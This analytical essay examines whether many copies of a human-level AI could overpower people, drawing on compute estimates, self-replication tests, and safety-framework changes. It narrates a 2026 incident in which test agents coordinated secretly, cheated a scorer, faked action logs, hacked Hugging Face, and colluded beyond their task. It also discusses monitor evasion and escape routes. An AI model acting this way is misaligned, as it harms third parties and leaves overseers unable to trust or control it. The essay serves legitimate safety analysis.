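Holden Karnofsky, who later led the rewrite of Anthropic's safety framework, argued in 2022 that even AI systems of roughly human ability could defeat humanity if there were enough of them and they worked together. He made the argument in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, an essay on his blog Cold Takes. Writers such as the philosopher Nick Bostrom had concentrated on AI far more intelligent than any human, which could invent decisive weapons or outwit everyone who tried to stop it.

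### A rival population

Karnofsky starts with a single AI that can do more or less any intellectual work a person could do remotely from a computer. He assumes that training it costs far more than running it, just as Microsoft spent far more developing Windows than anyone spends running it. A company that has just trained the system therefore already has enough computing power to run several hundred million copies for a year. That is more than a thousand times Google's staff, and between 5% and 10% of the world's working-age population.

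If the copies do paid work, and they or their owners spend the earnings on more chips, there could soon be billions of copies. Karnofsky adds that the copies could research ways to run more of themselves on the same chips. That would be a form of AI improving AI, but his argument doesn't depend on it, because buying more chips is enough to increase the number of copies. If each copy earned as much as a well-paid engineer or trader, their combined economy might rival the human one.

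He then supposes that the copies coordinate to overthrow humanity, leaving aside why they would want to. People could still switch off the copies' servers, so the copies would first need a base safe from shutdown. They might use persuasion, payment or threats to get people to rent property and servers for them. They might also make a company's own servers appear to be doing ordinary work. From such a base they could gather money, allies and weapons. Until then, most copies would behave well because isolated rebellions would fail, and people would keep adding copies because they were profitable.

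Karnofsky compares the copies to a huge, fast-growing population of skilled people on another planet who are trying to bring down civilisation over the internet. The comparison is a good answer to the claim that AI is harmless without a body. It is less useful for thinking about shutdown, because nobody on Earth could cut the power on another planet, whereas the copies would run in buildings that people own.

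### How many copies one training run could support

Karnofsky's number comes from a short calculation. He assumes that training takes 10³⁰ operations and that running one copy takes 10¹⁴ operations a second:

10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds

A year has about 3.2 × 10⁷ seconds, so this is equivalent to roughly 300 million copies running for one year. How many copies could run at once depends on how long the training took. If the chips did all the training in 100 days, they could run more than a billion copies at a time.

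Both inputs are guesses, adapted from a report by Ajeya Cotra that used the human brain as a guide to how much computing power AI would need. The report's central estimate for running the system was ten times higher than the one used here, and changing that input alone would cut the result to 30 million copy-years. But its central estimate for training was also higher, and Karnofsky says that using both central estimates would give more copies.

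A calculation for language models gives a much smaller answer. These models read and write tokens, which are pieces of text averaging about three quarters of a word. Generating a token takes about two operations for each of the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, because the computer must also work backwards through the model to find out how to adjust it. The computing power that trained a model on D tokens can therefore generate three times as many:

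(6 × parameters × D) ÷ (2 × parameters) = 3D

The computing power used to train a model on 10¹⁴ tokens can generate 3 × 10¹⁴ tokens, whatever the model's size. At 10 tokens a second, a little faster than people think in words, one copy generates about 3.2 × 10⁸ tokens a year. The computing power used for training is therefore enough for about one million copy-years of work. If training took 100 days, the same hardware could run 3.5 million copies at once.

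This is about 300 times fewer than Karnofsky's figure, because the two calculations assume different amounts of training for systems that take the same computing power to run. A language model that uses 10¹⁴ operations a second to produce 10 tokens a second has five trillion parameters, and training it on 10¹⁴ tokens takes 3 × 10²⁷ operations. Karnofsky's system takes more than 300 times as many operations to train.

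The number of copies depends on how developers use their extra computing power. Each copy of a larger model takes more computing power to run, so developers can run more copies if they instead train a model of the same size for longer. Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives scores, is one way to do this because it adds training without enlarging the model.

*Counting AGIs*, an essay on the likely number of human-level AI systems, recounts an estimate by Tom Davidson that shows both effects. He calculated that the chips that trained GPT-4 could run about 300,000 copies of it at 10 tokens a second. He supposed that each later generation would have ten times the parameters and ten times the training data. Training would take a hundred times the computing power, but running each copy would take ten times as much, so the number of copies would rise only tenfold with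 each generation, to three million and then 30 million.

### How many workers existing chips could run

Companies can use more chips than they used for one training run, and a worker may need more or fewer than 10 tokens a second. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* addressed both problems in October 2025. It estimated that OpenAI's models generated about 19 trillion tokens a day. A person thinking in words for eight hours uses about 240,000 tokens, which would make OpenAI's output equal to that of 80 million workers. But GPT-5 used between 100,000 and one million tokens on software tasks that take a person an hour. By that measure, OpenAI's output equals that of between 2.4 million and 24 million workers.

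Epoch combined the two methods into an estimate of seven million, with a 90% confidence interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. Dividing OpenAI's computing power by one estimate for the human brain, 10¹⁵ operations a second, gives only about 100,000, while using Karnofsky's estimate of 10¹⁴ gives about a million. None of these figures deserves much weight on its own.

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) looked at a much larger pool, all the Nvidia Blackwell chips sold by the end of 2025, which made up about 40% of the world's AI computing power. Running a model like Kimi K2.6, a leading open Chinese model, these chips could produce between 500 million and 20 billion tokens a second. That is enough for between 50 million and two billion workers at 10 tokens a second each. The low figure is more relevant here because it is for tasks where the model must keep a very long text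 in view, as agents often must. The best American models are probably larger than Kimi K2.6, so the same chips would support fewer workers running them. But Epoch expects capacity to grow by a factor of 3.4 each year.

| Estimate | Chips counted | What one worker needs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky | Those that trained one future system | 10¹⁴ operations a second | About 300 million copy-years |
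| Language-model calculation | Those that trained a model on 10¹⁴ tokens | 10 tokens a second | About 1 million copy-years |
| Davidson, in *Counting AGIs* | Those that trained GPT-4 | 10 tokens a second | 300,000 at once |
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Those OpenAI used to run its models | A blend of human thinking speed and tokens per task | 7 million at once (400,000 to 300 million) |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | All Blackwell chips | 10 tokens a second | 50 million to 2 billion at once |

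People disagree about which chips to count. *Counting AGIs* mostly assumes that a company would run its system on about as many chips as it used for training, because rivals would be competing for the rest and governments might restrict access. One reader objected that a company with human-level AI could outbid every other customer for chips, since it could turn them directly into revenue, and that a stolen or escaped model could run anywhere. The reply in the essay's defense was that long-term contracts tie up many of the chips. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, most of the world's AI computing power probably doesn't go to frontier AI, so a company that won this bidding could gain many more chips.

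These numbers don't mean that AI could do the jobs of that many people today. Epoch's figure of seven million workers applies only to tasks that AI can already do, whereas Karnofsky's argument depends on copies that can do nearly all of a skilled person's remote work. If such a system were built, the chips to run millions of copies would already be in place.

The size of the population would matter most if AI then stopped improving. *Counting AGIs* calls this an "AI coldsnap" and suggests it might happen because technical progress stalls near human level, a war cuts off the supply of chips, governments impose a pause, or companies hold back out of caution. There would be no intelligence explosion, but companies could still run as many copies as their chips allowed.

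### What copies have besides numbers

Commercial models commonly write 35 tokens a second or more, about four times as fast as people think in words, and they don't sleep. To some extent, a company can choose between running more copies and running faster ones. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario by the AI Futures Project, predicts that by the end of 2027 a leading company could use 6% of its computing power to run a million copies at 50 times human thinking speed, which is as much thinking as 50 million people do. The forecast assumes large efficiency gains from automated research, so it isn't an estimate for a world without self-improvement, but it illustrates the trade-off. Extra speed helps more than extra copies when each step of a plan depends on the one before, but neither helps much when the next step has to wait for a factory or for someone to answer an email.

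Copying a model also copies every skill it learned in training, whereas each new surgeon or engineer takes decades to raise and train. Epoch AI points out that if millions of copies could also learn from their daily work and share what they learned, they would gather knowledge much faster than people do. At present, a model's parameters normally stay fixed while it works, so a copy's new lessons reach other copies only if it writes them down or if its developer retrains the model.

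Finally, copies start with the same dispositions. If training has given a model a hidden aim, every copy has it, and each can make a good guess at what the others would do. Human conspirators have to find one another, and each new recruit might inform on the rest. A company that runs a thousand copies of a misaligned model might therefore have all of them working against it, which would be unlikely with a thousand human employees.

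### Would the copies succeed?

Every copy needs chips that somebody owns. Karnofsky accepts that this dependence would make a takeover harder but doubts that it would prevent one. If AI systems ran much of the economy, people who shut down the rebellious ones would lose the use of much of their own equipment.

The more chips the copies need, the harder they would be to hide. On Epoch's figures for Blackwell chips, a million copies of a model like Kimi K2.6 would need about 1,700 chips for tasks with short texts and about 68,000 for tasks with very long ones. A cloud provider might not notice anything odd about a customer renting 1,700 chips, but hiding 68,000 would be much harder, and copies of a larger model would need more still. This is a real obstacle mainly for copies that have to find their own computers, rather than for copies that people are already running on purpose.

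It is less clear that the copies would cooperate. Karnofsky notes that they could communicate in many ways, for example by opening email accounts, but they would also need a reason to. Identical copies may not have the same goals. If training has taught a model to seek a high score on whatever task it is given, two copies with different tasks have different goals, like two runners who each want to win the same race. Current models show some signs of this kind of motive. METR found that agents routinely tried to cheat on its hardest tests. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* suggests that a model might start a "rogue deployment", in which unauthorised copies run inside the company that made it, simply to get more computing power for a hard task. It might do this because training rewards it for convincing people that it has succeeded.

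Even copies with separate aims may benefit from helping one another. The one large real case of many agents acting together is the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026. A model whose aim concerns the state of the world, rather than its own score, would have a stronger reason to help its copies, since any of them could achieve that aim. How likely copies are to cooperate therefore depends on how training misaligns them, which Karnofsky's essay deliberately leaves open.

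He also considers whether competition between companies would protect people, since each company would have its own AI systems. He replies that it wouldn't if all the systems joined forces against humans. That is true, but it assumes that the systems would cooperate, which is in doubt. This assumption is much stronger for models from different companies, because they don't share parameters. If only one company's model were misaligned, its copies would face opposition from other AI systems as well as from people.

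Copies would also share weaknesses. A trick that fools one copy will probably fool most of them, and a million workers with the same blind spot may all miss the same solution. The exponent λ in the growth equation for research accounts for this. If λ is 0.6, a thousand times as many researchers make progress only about 63 times as fast. Something similar probably holds for planning a takeover, so a population of copies may be less formidable than an equal number of varied human experts. But shared weaknesses help defenders only if the defenders find them in time, and the defence can have the same weaknesses. Agents produce more work than people can read, so companies use AI to monitor AI, and the monitor may sometimes be a copy of the same model. OpenAI says a model might undermine its safeguards by, among other things, colluding with the models that oversee it.

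People might also notice what was happening. Karnofsky expects some warning signs, but he points out that civil wars have them too, and that people can go from peace to fighting very quickly once they see a chance to win together. The comparison slightly understates the defenders' advantage, because a company can record every word its models produce, while few governments can read everything their citizens write. But the company might not understand those records, since GPT-6.2 Astra was better than its predecessor at evading some of the monitors that read its reasoning.

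### Copies outside a company's control

In most of Karnofsky's essay, people create the copies themselves because it is profitable. He also considers a world in which people are careful and use only a small part of the available computing power for human-level AI. This could be more dangerous in one respect, because a single escaped system could rent or break into computers, make a few copies, earn money and expand, with few other AI systems competing for work or server space. Karnofsky cites the researcher Carl Shulman, who describes such a world as full of dry tinder waiting for a spark.

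METR analysed this possibility in 2024 under the name rogue replication. The model would have to obtain its own weights, find computers to run on, start working copies there and keep them running while people tried to shut them down. To grow, the copies would also have to earn more than their chips cost. Epoch's 2025 figures suggest that this could be the easy part, since GPT-5 could do a software task for between $1 and $10 when an engineer might charge $50 to $100. But the profit margin would shrink if lawful copies sold the same work at close to cost, as they increasingly do.

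The UK government's AI Security Institute tests the separate steps with a set of simplified tasks called RepliBench. According to the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on 11 of these tasks, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. The models were better at obtaining money and computing power than at installing themselves on new computers and staying there.

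These scores overstate how close the models were, because a real attempt would have to complete every step undetected. A model with a 60% chance of completing each of four steps would complete all four only 13% of the time. The institute thought models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions at that point, and it had seen no model try to replicate without being told to.

In May 2026 the research group Palisade tested whether AI models could hack into computers and install working copies of a model there. Min (2026) reports in *AI models can hack computers and self-replicate onto new machines* that a small version of Alibaba's Qwen copied itself successfully in 33% of attempts. In one run, after a single instruction, it spread through four computers in four countries in under three hours before the researchers stopped it. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81% of attempts, but it was installing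 Qwen rather than itself, because Anthropic does not release Claude's weights. A year earlier, Anthropic's best model had succeeded in 6%, according to Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*.

The outside experts Live Science interviewed were less alarmed. The researchers had told the models to replicate, given them the tools and pointed them at computers with deliberate security flaws. The experts also noted that the largest models need too much hardware to run on most machines, and that moving such large files across a well-monitored network would attract attention. But Landymore, in *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, quotes Palisade's director, Jeffrey Ladish, as warning that people may soon be unable to shut down a rogue AI because it could copy itself to thousands of computers.

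Ladish may be right about shutdown, but small models are the most able to spread in this way. Thousands of ordinary computers could run thousands of copies of a model like the smaller Qwen, which would be a serious criminal nuisance and very hard to eradicate. They could not run a population as large or as capable as the one Karnofsky describes. A leading model would have to steal its own closely guarded weights and then find large numbers of advanced chips to create such a population, and the Palisade experiment tested neither step. Its results are most worrying because small models have kept catching up with the abilities of older large ones.

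### Why replication stopped being a threshold

The three leading companies once treated self-replication as a warning sign in its own right. Anthropic was the first to demote it, in October 2024. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company had wanted some threshold in place while it identified the threats, and had since concluded that replication at the level it first had in mind did not call for stricter safeguards.

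Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* (2024) had a similar threshold, which a model would reach if it could acquire resources on its own and use them to run and sustain more copies of itself on rented hardware. The company feared that people could misuse such a model on a very large scale, because a lack of resources would no longer limit them. Nine months later, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025) no longer included autonomy among its areas of risk, and the body of the document doesn't explain why. Version 2.0 introduced two levels for models that understand their situation and can get around oversight, which suggests that the company had become more interested in whether a model could deceive its developers than in what it might do after leaving them.

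OpenAI demoted replication from full tracking in April 2025, saying that its account of the threat was not yet mature enough. It fully tracks a risk only if the risk is plausible, measurable, severe and new, and the harm would be immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI's definition of replication also excludes cases where the model relies on abilities that the company tracks separately. A model that spread by hacking, as in Palisade's experiment, would therefore count as a cybersecurity risk, a category in which GPT-6 Astra has since reached the Critical level.

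The companies had reasonable grounds for these decisions at the time. Models were poor at replicating, and a model that can copy itself is not dangerous if it can do little else. The case for demotion is weaker now, because the ability has improved quickly and RepliBench and Palisade's experiment have shown that researchers can measure much of it. OpenAI planned to start tracking replication in full if the threat became clear enough. The severity of the harm is still uncertain, and depends mainly on how capable the copies are and how many chips they can get.

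Restoring the old thresholds would still leave out Karnofsky's main scenario, because they all concerned a model that copies itself, and he expects people to do most of the copying. OpenAI requires a new assessment after a significant change in how it deploys an existing model, but its examples are releasing the weights, allowing outsiders to fine-tune the model and adding major features, not running a hundred times as many copies.

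## The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026

In July 2026, about 1,200 AI agents that OpenAI was supposed to be testing in isolation found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Most of the agents were copies of one model, so the case is direct evidence on whether many copies of one system would act together. The agents became more capable by sharing what they learned, without any AI improving AI.

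### From a request for help to an attack

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a cybersecurity test with 898 tasks. In each task, an agent must break into a piece of software through a specified flaw and retrieve a "flag", data that proves it got in. OpenAI ran the test with some safeguards turned off to measure the models' full ability. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model. Some of these were impossible because the specified flaw did not offer a way in.

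The trouble had started in May, when an agent in a training run needed a file it couldn't reach and left a note in an internal service that supplied software packages, asking other agents to upload the file. Other agents found such notes and added their own until the service became a message board. An OpenAI team noticed some of this in late May. According to OpenAI's technical report, a security alert on June 27 led staff to agents that were using the board during an ExploitGym run, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run. On July 4 the agents' activity knocked out the service. The security team rebuilt it, which happened to erase the board, but the team's leaders did not understand how much the agents had been communicating. Cybersecurity tests resumed on July 7.

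The agents started a new board the next day. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) traces it to one agent that had concluded its task was impossible and posted a request for help. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted more than a thousand messages, and they soon worked out how to generate the flag for any task. They could have submitted these flags and received full marks, but they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and inferred that a scorer would examine their transcripts and reject any flag obtained in the wrong way. Much of what the agents did next, including the attack, was an attempt to get around this check, which OpenAI's version of the test didn't have.

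Hundreds of agents divided up the work. On July 10 they found login credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed on the internet, and on July 11 they used previously unknown flaws to run commands on the company's servers. METR counted 533 agents already established on the board by then, and more than 90% of them quickly joined in. The attackers went from running code on one server to administrator-level control of several groups of servers in under 13 hours. They downloaded four private code repositories. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that, according to Hugging Face, they also accessed five customer datasets.

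The attack faded early on July 12, when a large share of the agents, including all the main coordinators, stopped running at the same time. METR doesn't know why. Hugging Face locked out the rest on July 13 and disclosed the breach on July 16, but OpenAI still did not know that its agents were responsible. On July 19, agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters, and a security alert prompted the company to investigate. It connected the two break-ins the next day and announced this publicly the day after that.

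### What the agents were after

METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it, and less to find answers, because many of them were already confident that their tasks had none. OpenAI and Hugging Face give more weight to the search for answers. On either account, the agents were trying to pass a test, not to take power. But that narrow goal led some of them to seek quite general power over other people's computers. OpenAI found that these agents had stopped reasoning about their own tasks and were collecting credentials and access because these might be useful to the group.

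The agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task and unethical. METR found that they joined anyway because they expected it to help with the cheating and because they were generally inclined to help their peers. In one case OpenAI describes, an agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as permission. Some agents refused to take part, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data.

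At least a fifth of the agents in METR's dataset showed a clear interest in tampering with the records of their own actions. About 7% of the transcripts contained faked entries, though all the fakes METR found were small, obvious tests. The agents' stated aim was always to trick the automated scorer. Greenblatt (2026), one of the three investigators, adds in a summary that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. This is only partly reassuring, because a false record that fools a scorer could also fool a person who reads it.

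METR based its conclusions on about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words long, which its investigators studied over six days at OpenAI. They had to leave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. They found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and they could not rule out that it had lied to them. They could not question the main model because OpenAI had shut it down. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, although METR says the report notes every removal that was important to its conclusions.

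The agreed scope of METR's investigation excluded some of the most important questions: how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The investigation also did not cover the later break-in at OpenAI. The evidence that the agents' only goal was to pass their test therefore applies to about one week in July.

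### Why the copies cooperated

These agents had separate tasks and scores, yet some accepted a serious risk of failing their own task to help the others. For example, agents near the end of their budgets set up scripts to send information about the scorer to the board after their runs ended. They could not observe the scoring themselves because it began only then. METR thinks the group reached several milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached even with much more time. In this case, having many copies made new kinds of experiment possible and sped up the work.

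OpenAI says this happened because it had trained models to work in teams, and the habit spread to situations where they were supposed to work alone. The main model had also been in training while the first message board was available, and unauthorised communication became more common over a training run that contributed to that model. If this explanation is right, copies don't cooperate automatically, and developers may be able to train them not to cooperate without permission. OpenAI says it is now teaching its models to distrust unauthorised instructions from other agents. This is difficult because customers want agents that work well in teams.

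The cooperation was effective but far from perfect. Agents overwrote one another's work and ignored requests to pause. One announced a risky step and gave the others about 40 seconds to object. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, they had to invent a way to sign messages. But the agents, which included copies of two different models, developed this cooperation in five days with no one organising them from outside.

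A takeover by mass copying would require much more. These agents didn't need to earn money or find somewhere to run, because OpenAI had started them and was supplying their computers. There were about a thousand of them, not millions. They also weren't determined to resist shutdown. When Hugging Face cut off their access, at least one took it for a temporary fault and decided to wait. So the fact that people stopped this attack is weak evidence that they could stop copies that were trying to survive. It is weaker still because OpenAI took eleven days to notice what its agents were doing, and the main coordinators had stopped for unknown reasons. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, an investigator writing for Planned Obsolescence calls the incident a major warning shot that may be the last.

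### Whether the models had already reached Critical

About 95% of the agents METR studied were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and never intended to release. The rest were GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on the market. OpenAI had rated Sol High for cybersecurity and below High for self-improvement. In its main account of the incident, OpenAI reported no rating in either category for the internal model and described it only as comparable in scale to Sol. A third model, related to the then-unreleased Astra, took part in the break-in at OpenAI on July 19 but not in the attack on Hugging Face.

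Critics soon argued that OpenAI had already passed the Critical level for cybersecurity, at which its safety framework requires a halt to development. A model reaches this level if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal.

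Nolan (2026) reported the dispute in Fortune on July 25. Tyler Johnson of the Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, said that on a plain reading of the framework the models had reached Critical, because they had worked alone over a weekend and combined several unknown flaws. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI read it the same way. Johnson conceded that the phrase "all severity levels" was vague, and that a model might first have to show it could take deep control of an operating system. OpenAI did not answer the question and said it would publish a technical report after its review.

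Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) confirmed that the company had assessed GPT-5.6 Sol as High, not Critical. This left open whether a Critical model had been involved, because the internal model that did most of the work in the break-in had not been rated.

OpenAI has a reasonable case on the first condition, since breaking into a few organisations' systems does not show that a model could break into many critical ones. It has a weaker case on the second, because its own technical report says the incident demonstrated that agents working together can successfully attack "hardened production environments". OpenAI could reply that its framework rates individual models and that hundreds of agents did together what one could not, but a company that runs thousands of copies needs to know what they can do together. A test meant to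 keep agents apart won't measure that.

The critics' second complaint concerned the safeguards against misalignment that a High cybersecurity rating requires before large-scale internal use. In February, OpenAI had argued that an earlier model, GPT-5.3-Codex, did not need them because it could not work independently for long periods. Johnson pointed out that the models in the July attack clearly could. OpenAI later said that only a small number of its staff had used the internal model, so this might not have counted as large-scale internal use. Running tens of thousands of agents at once still seems to require the same precautions.

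### The pause and the new safeguards

After the break-in, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that the company had never before paused any part of AI development over safety concerns. The break-in was only one reason for the pause. On August 7, OpenAI had also announced that it could not rule out Critical cybersecurity ability in Astra.

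According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company now isolates its test environments more strictly. It also monitors all reinforcement learning training and all evaluations in which models at least as capable as Sol use tools. If the monitors report a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. The monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed for the work it covers.

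These measures address a gap in how OpenAI used its monitors, which already read models' reasoning but had not been applied to the tests in which the attack began. OpenAI estimates that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But it made that estimate by running the monitors on an attack it already understood, after improving them with the incident in mind, so the result is weaker evidence of how they would handle a new kind of attack or a model that hid its reasoning.

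OpenAI based Astra's Critical rating in September partly on tests in which the model found unknown flaws in a well-defended browser and operating system. Astra used these flaws to take full control of the operating system, the kind of feat Johnson had suggested a Critical rating might require. In July, agents had also taken full control of one of OpenAI's own machines, but by adapting a published exploit. OpenAI also gave Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol the hardest ExploitGym tasks, along with opportunities to attack the surrounding systems. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack those systems in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. This suggests that training had improved Astra's behaviour, though Astra often recognises when it is being tested.

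### California's lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16, alleging that the company misled the public about its safety practices and endangered people by developing advanced models without adequate safeguards. According to the complaint, as reported by Xinhua, OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. The state is seeking financial penalties, any profits from the alleged violations, and court orders forcing the company to change its practices.

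OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the lawsuit singles out the company for a problem that every major AI lab has identified, as Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. That does not answer the charge that OpenAI ignored warnings about its own agents, though other companies' agents may misbehave in similar ways. Huo (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, quotes Bonta's claim that the attack was "entirely foreseeable". OpenAI's own timeline gives this some support, since about six weeks before the attack its staff had seen agents using a message board and reaching the internet without permission.

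## Sudden gains from unused computing power and unused ability

METR thinks OpenAI's agents together achieved things in July that one agent probably could not have achieved alone, though nobody had retrained the models that week. The models already had the ability, but the test had not been set up to show it.

Unused ability, called a capability overhang, takes several forms. Existing chips may be able to do more with a better algorithm. A trained model may have skills that appear only with the right prompt, the right tools, or much more time to think. A company may also have a model whose abilities the public has never seen, which is an overhang only from the public's point of view.

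### The original hardware argument

The idea of sudden gains from unused resources began with computing power. In *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (2010), Shulman and Sandberg examined a popular argument that cheap processing power would bring human-level AI within a few decades. In *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), Sandberg explained that the outcome depends on what limits AI.

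If hardware is the obstacle to human-level AI, the first such system will need about as much computing power as its builders can afford. They will have little left for extra copies, and the supply of new chips will limit further progress. If the obstacle is software, chips will keep improving while researchers search for the missing idea. Once they find it, they can immediately run many copies, or very fast ones. The change should therefore be fairly gradual if human-level AI arrives early and sudden and large if it arrives late.

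The jump could be very large. Suppose that the computing power a dollar buys doubles every two years, and that the software arrives 20 years after the hardware was good enough to run it. After those ten doublings, a budget that would once have paid for running a single copy would pay for running about a thousand.

Muehlhauser and Bostrom (2014), in *Why We Need Friendly AI*, list this "computing overhang" separately from recursive self-improvement as a reason control could pass to machines suddenly. Copies of an AI could spread across the available hardware and soon outnumber people. Salamon (2011) similarly notes that software, unlike a brain, can move to faster hardware. Sandberg expected an overhang to feed an intelligence explosion, but the initial jump comes from installing finished software on existing chips and doesn't require such an explosion.

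So far, AI has developed more like Sandberg's gradual case. Companies built today's models by spending enormous sums on chips, and the first system to match people at most work will probably also strain its developer's budget. The old kind of overhang could still return if work on new models stopped while chip production continued. *Superintelligence 27*, a reading group's guide to Bostrom's 2014 book, summarises his view that faster hardware progress means a larger overhang. If computing power grows 3.4-fold a year, as Epoch expects, a two-year pause in training new models would leave nearly twelve times as much of it for the next one. A pause that also slowed chip production would avoid much of this increase, and a fall in demand for chips might too.

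### Ten times as many copies on the same chips

An overhang doesn't require idle chips. Suppose a company's chips are fully occupied running 100,000 copies of a model. Its engineers then find a way to run the model at a tenth of the cost, perhaps by storing its parameters less precisely or by wasting less of each chip's time. The same chips can now run

100,000 × 10 = 1,000,000 copies

with no new training. Each copy is no more capable than before, so a test of a single copy would give the same result, but there are ten times as many of them. At Epoch's growth rate, it would take nearly two years for the supply of chips to grow that much. A software update could reach a data centre in days.

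The company would probably do this because customers wanted more work done. It could also keep 100,000 copies and let each one do ten times as much thinking.

A tenfold saving can come from three improvements that each cut the cost by a little more than half. If they come months apart, people have longer to notice how fast the number of copies is growing. The risk of surprise is greatest when a company finds a large saving just after building a model that is dangerous in large numbers.

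### Skills that prompts and tools bring out

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, tried to measure how much people could get out of a model after its main training. They reviewed techniques such as teaching a model to use a web browser, asking it to reason step by step, and having it produce many answers and pick one. To compare such different things, they asked how much extra training would have improved the model equally. If a model trained with computing power C performs as well with the technique as an ordinary model trained with C′, then

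compute-equivalent gain = C′ ÷ C

In one example, a model with six billion parameters wrote 100 solutions to each maths problem, and a second model, fine-tuned to judge solutions, chose the best. Together they beat a model with 175 billion parameters that had taken about 26 times as much computing power to train. Training the judge took about 0.05% of the computing power of the original training run, but each answer then took 200 times as much computing power to produce. In another example, GPT-3.5 ran inside a program that explored several solutions and learned from its failures. It outscored GPT-4 used with a simple prompt on a coding test, though GPT-4 had probably taken ten times as much training.

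Most of the techniques improved performance by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would, and some by more than a twentyfold increase would. Fine-tuning a model to use them typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

These figures are rough. Davidson and colleagues took them from other people's papers, and inventors tend to test a technique where it does well. A gain can also look huge only because extra training hardly helps on that test. For one maths benchmark, their formula gave a gain of 1.2 million, and they admit that some such estimates look implausible. Many gains are narrow, just as a calculator helps only with arithmetic, and the researchers suspect that techniques used together on the same task add less than their separate gains suggest.

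Much of what they measured is no longer an overhang, because developers have since built it into their products. Current reasoning models, for example, think step by step without being asked. But tests can still miss abilities that better tools would reveal. *Frontier Lag* (2026) cites Apollo Research's observation that models that fail a task without tools or supporting software often succeed with them.

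People disagree about how much supporting software can add to a model's abilities. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026), a paper on coding agents, argues that a team of models cannot exceed the ceiling of its best member. METR's judgement about the July attack seems to conflict with this. The two may be compatible if the ceiling means what the best model could do with everything the others had found out, but then testing that model alone won't reveal the ceiling.

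Since nobody knows which technique will come next, Davidson and colleagues suggest a safety buffer, with precautions beginning below the level of ability considered dangerous. Anthropic's 2023 rules included something like this, counting a task as passed if the model succeeded one time in ten. How well a buffer works depends on a guess about how large it needs to be. Testing again when the tools improve also helps, but *Audit the Scaffold* finds that safety frameworks mostly call for new tests after further training.

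### Letting a model think for longer

AlphaGo Zero, a program that DeepMind trained to play Go, is the clearest demonstration of what thinking time can do. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) reports that the finished program had a rating of 3,055, roughly professional level, when it chose its moves without looking ahead. When it searched through possible continuations before each move, its rating was 5,185, with no change to the trained network. The best human players were rated in the low 3,000s, and none could beat the program when it used search.

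Language models used to gain much less from extra time, because they lost track of what they were doing or got stuck. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, by the UK's AI Security Institute and the security company Irregular, reports that this began to change with models released in November 2025. Recent models could make good use of 10 to 50 times as many tokens as testers typically allowed for hacking tasks. About 8% of the institute's tasks were solvable only after it raised the limit from 10 million to 50 million tokens. A run at the higher limit cost about $10 on average.

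In later work, AISI's *More compute, more capability* measured how this affected the length of hacking task that the best models could complete 80% of the time. That length rose from about two hours of skilled human work with 2.5 million tokens per task to about 14 hours with 50 million. The institute had previously estimated, using the smaller budget, that the length was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, new models would have taken about 13 months to bring the same sevenfold increase (2.8 doublings).

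This is a measured case of existing models having an ability that the usual test did not show. It is strong evidence that a company could judge a model safe based on an outdated picture of what it can do, even if no one made a mistake in the test.

The gains are much less uniform outside hacking. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, gave six models far more tokens than usual on five other benchmarks:

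| Benchmark | Usual limit (tokens) | Raised limit (tokens) | Average gain (points out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, advanced mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, expert knowledge | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench, work at a computer's command line | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
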